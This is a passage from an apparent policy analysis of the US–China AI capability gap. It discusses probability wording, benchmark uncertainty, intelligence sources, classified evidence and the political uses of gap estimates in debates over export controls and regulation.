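| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
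| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, but it didn't define "probably". One reader might take it to mean a 60 percent chance and another a 90 percent chance.

CAISI's results allow a rough check. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1.7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, and the combined standard error of the two scores was about 3.4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known, there is about a 69 percent chance that GLM-5.2 was really better on that benchmark, or "likely" in the directive's terms. On PortBench it scored 2.1 points lower, with a combined error of 7 points, so the chance that it was really better was about 38 percent, or "unlikely".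 GLM-5.2 led on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI gives errors for both models, but never by more than 1.3 times the combined error. "Probably" in the directive's sense reasonably summarizes that comparison, though GLM-5.2 also had to beat every other open-weight model.

The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence, so an analyst can call something likely and have low confidence in that judgment. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. CAISI has no such scale. CAISI and UK AISI came closest when they labelled the K3 results "preliminary" and warned of the wide error range in K3's overall cyber score. But a statistical error range reflects only things like the number of tasks, not the chance that PortBench is a poor guide to software work in general or that Z.ai had a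 better model in-house. A confidence rating could take both possibilities into account.

CAISI's report also gives little attention to alternative explanations. It counters Z.ai's coding claim with a lower score on PortBench, an "uncontaminated" test. This suggests that contamination explains the difference, but the report doesn't discuss whether GLM-5.2 is worse at PortBench's long tasks, which would also explain it.

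Policymakers also want assessments quickly. CAISI dated its report July 8, 22 days after GLM-5.2's release, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so it was edited after that. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. A week allowed only a partial cyber assessment of K3, so a three-day report would probably have to rely on a few automated tests and the developer's claims. *H.R. 6275* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress that November, would instead require the department to report on China's advanced AI once a year. By the following July, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released new flagships.

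### What secret sources could add

A source inside a Chinese company could tell an analyst how long its staff had used a model before release, which is the least certain number in the correction for release lag. But this would leave a larger uncertainty in the benchmark scores unresolved. If Moonshot had used K3 internally for two months instead of two weeks, the corrected gap would shrink by six weeks, while K3's benchmark scores alone left a range of about three to seven months.

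Internal test results for Moonshot's next model would be much more useful, and its stolen weights would be more useful still, because American testers could run the model themselves. Even then, as with a downloaded model, their tests would set only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Hidden training runs are harder to find. The spies, intercepts and whistleblowers that Barnett and Scher propose can prove that a secret project exists but can rarely rule one out. If the agencies would detect a hidden run half the time, finding nothing would only halve the odds that there is one. An official who put the chance at 10 percent before the search should still put it at about 5 percent afterward.

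Smuggled chips are a more promising target. Epoch AI's estimate of their number is so uncertain partly because it relies on public sources. Intelligence agencies could watch the traders and shipping companies directly. The Action Plan also suggests using chip features that report location. These reports would be strong evidence of where those chips are, but smugglers have good reason to disable the feature, and a chip's location doesn't reveal whose model it is training.

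Secret sources might add most on leaders' intentions. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House hearing in April that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He thinks they want to use AI's power for other ends. The House Select Committee on China, which held the hearing, put more emphasis on military aims that same day. Its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes Beijing as seeking control of everything from chips to applications, partly to strengthen its armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, and public speeches and plans could support either emphasis. Private conversations might reveal which goal matters more to Chinese leaders, but leaders can disagree with one another or change their minds after a breakthrough.

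Secret collection would become much more important if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee, writes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to those models. If it did, CAISI could no longer download the strongest Chinese models, and its estimates would cover only the models Beijing allowed abroad.

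### When the public can't see the evidence

The same House report uses both open and secret evidence. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex. The report's public annexes cover state support for Chinese developers and Z.ai's links to the Chinese military's cyber force, a subject that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 leaves out.

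In their foreword, the committees' chairmen write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", particularly cyber. They cite a September report by an unnamed American developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3 from August, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the developer was right, Z.ai caught up on this skill about four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced, or five to six months counting from when Anthropic's staff were using it. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, the lag was six to seven months. The public evidence therefore shortens the old estimate by a month or two at most, and only for building complete attacks. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but the public can't assess it.

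Mixing sources also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. The committees consulted American developers and drew on the September advisory on distillation. If the agencies behind the advisory relied on the same developers' server records, any apparent agreement between industry and government would rest on one set of records. Classification makes such overlap hard for readers to discover.

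### Political uses of the gap

Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" went further than the CAISI evaluation he was announcing, which covered only one Chinese company, DeepSeek. The Action Plan justifies testing American models partly by saying that they preview what adversaries will have "in the near future", which assumes that the American lead is short. China Daily presented a 3 percent difference in scores as evidence that China was catching up.

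Anyone can compare Lutnick's statement with CAISI's published numbers, so exaggerating a result does less harm than pressuring the analysts who produce it. There is no public evidence that officials have changed those numbers. But Reuters reported in October that CAISI officials were to move to the White House, and Clayton now oversees the agencies that judge China's progress while leading a task force meant to keep America ahead. Pressure could push estimates in either direction, since a long lead would make the administration look good and a short one would help it argue against regulation.

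People also cite the gap in support of opposite policies, often without saying which gap their argument requires.

| Argument | Gap it needs |
|---|---|
| America is ahead today | Backward-looking, corrected for both sides' release lags |
| Defenders have time to prepare for a new cyber skill | Backward-looking, for that skill, ending when anyone can download a model that has it |
| Export controls or a crackdown on distillation would protect the lead | Forward-looking, estimated with and without the policy |
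| Regulation would let China overtake | Forward-looking, compared with the delay that the rules would cause |
| America can afford to slow down | Forward-looking, from the best unreleased American model to the best unreleased Chinese one |

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House in April that China was generally considered about seven months behind. He argued that its successes should increasingly be seen as part of a state-backed campaign of theft. The seven-month figure probably comes from Epoch AI's average of past gaps, which doesn't show how Chinese developers caught up. Mahmood's argument depends on how much slower they would be without American model outputs and hardware. Epoch AI's tentative finding that distillation makes computing power several times more effective supports his argument better than the seven-month figure does.

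Supporters of export controls can argue that a trailing country with a fixed supply of chips falls further behind each year. Opponents answer that shortages push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips and more efficient methods. Both claims are about how fast China will progress, so measuring today's gap can't settle the dispute.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, cited K3 as a reason not to regulate American companies. His argument is strongest if China is only weeks behind, because even a short delay could then erase America's lead. If the forward-looking gap is ten months, a rule that delays American developers by two months leaves most of the lead intact. Helen Toner and her co-authors made a similar point in 2023.

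The case for slowing down depends most heavily on secret information. Suppose the best public American model is 8 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one, and China gains 14 points a year. If American developers stopped there, China would catch up in about seven months. If they also had an unreleased model 3 points better, their lead would last more than nine months. But if a Chinese developer had an equally large hidden advantage, the lead would again last about seven. Supporters of a pause can add that a follower slows down when it has nothing new to copy. If China's pace fell to 10 points a year, an 11-point lead would last 13 months. Opponents can reply that Chinese developers have invented methods of their own, and that a pause would give them time to use these.

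CNAS argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do, not only at how far behind they are. The House report gives an example from South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That spring, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind the frontier.
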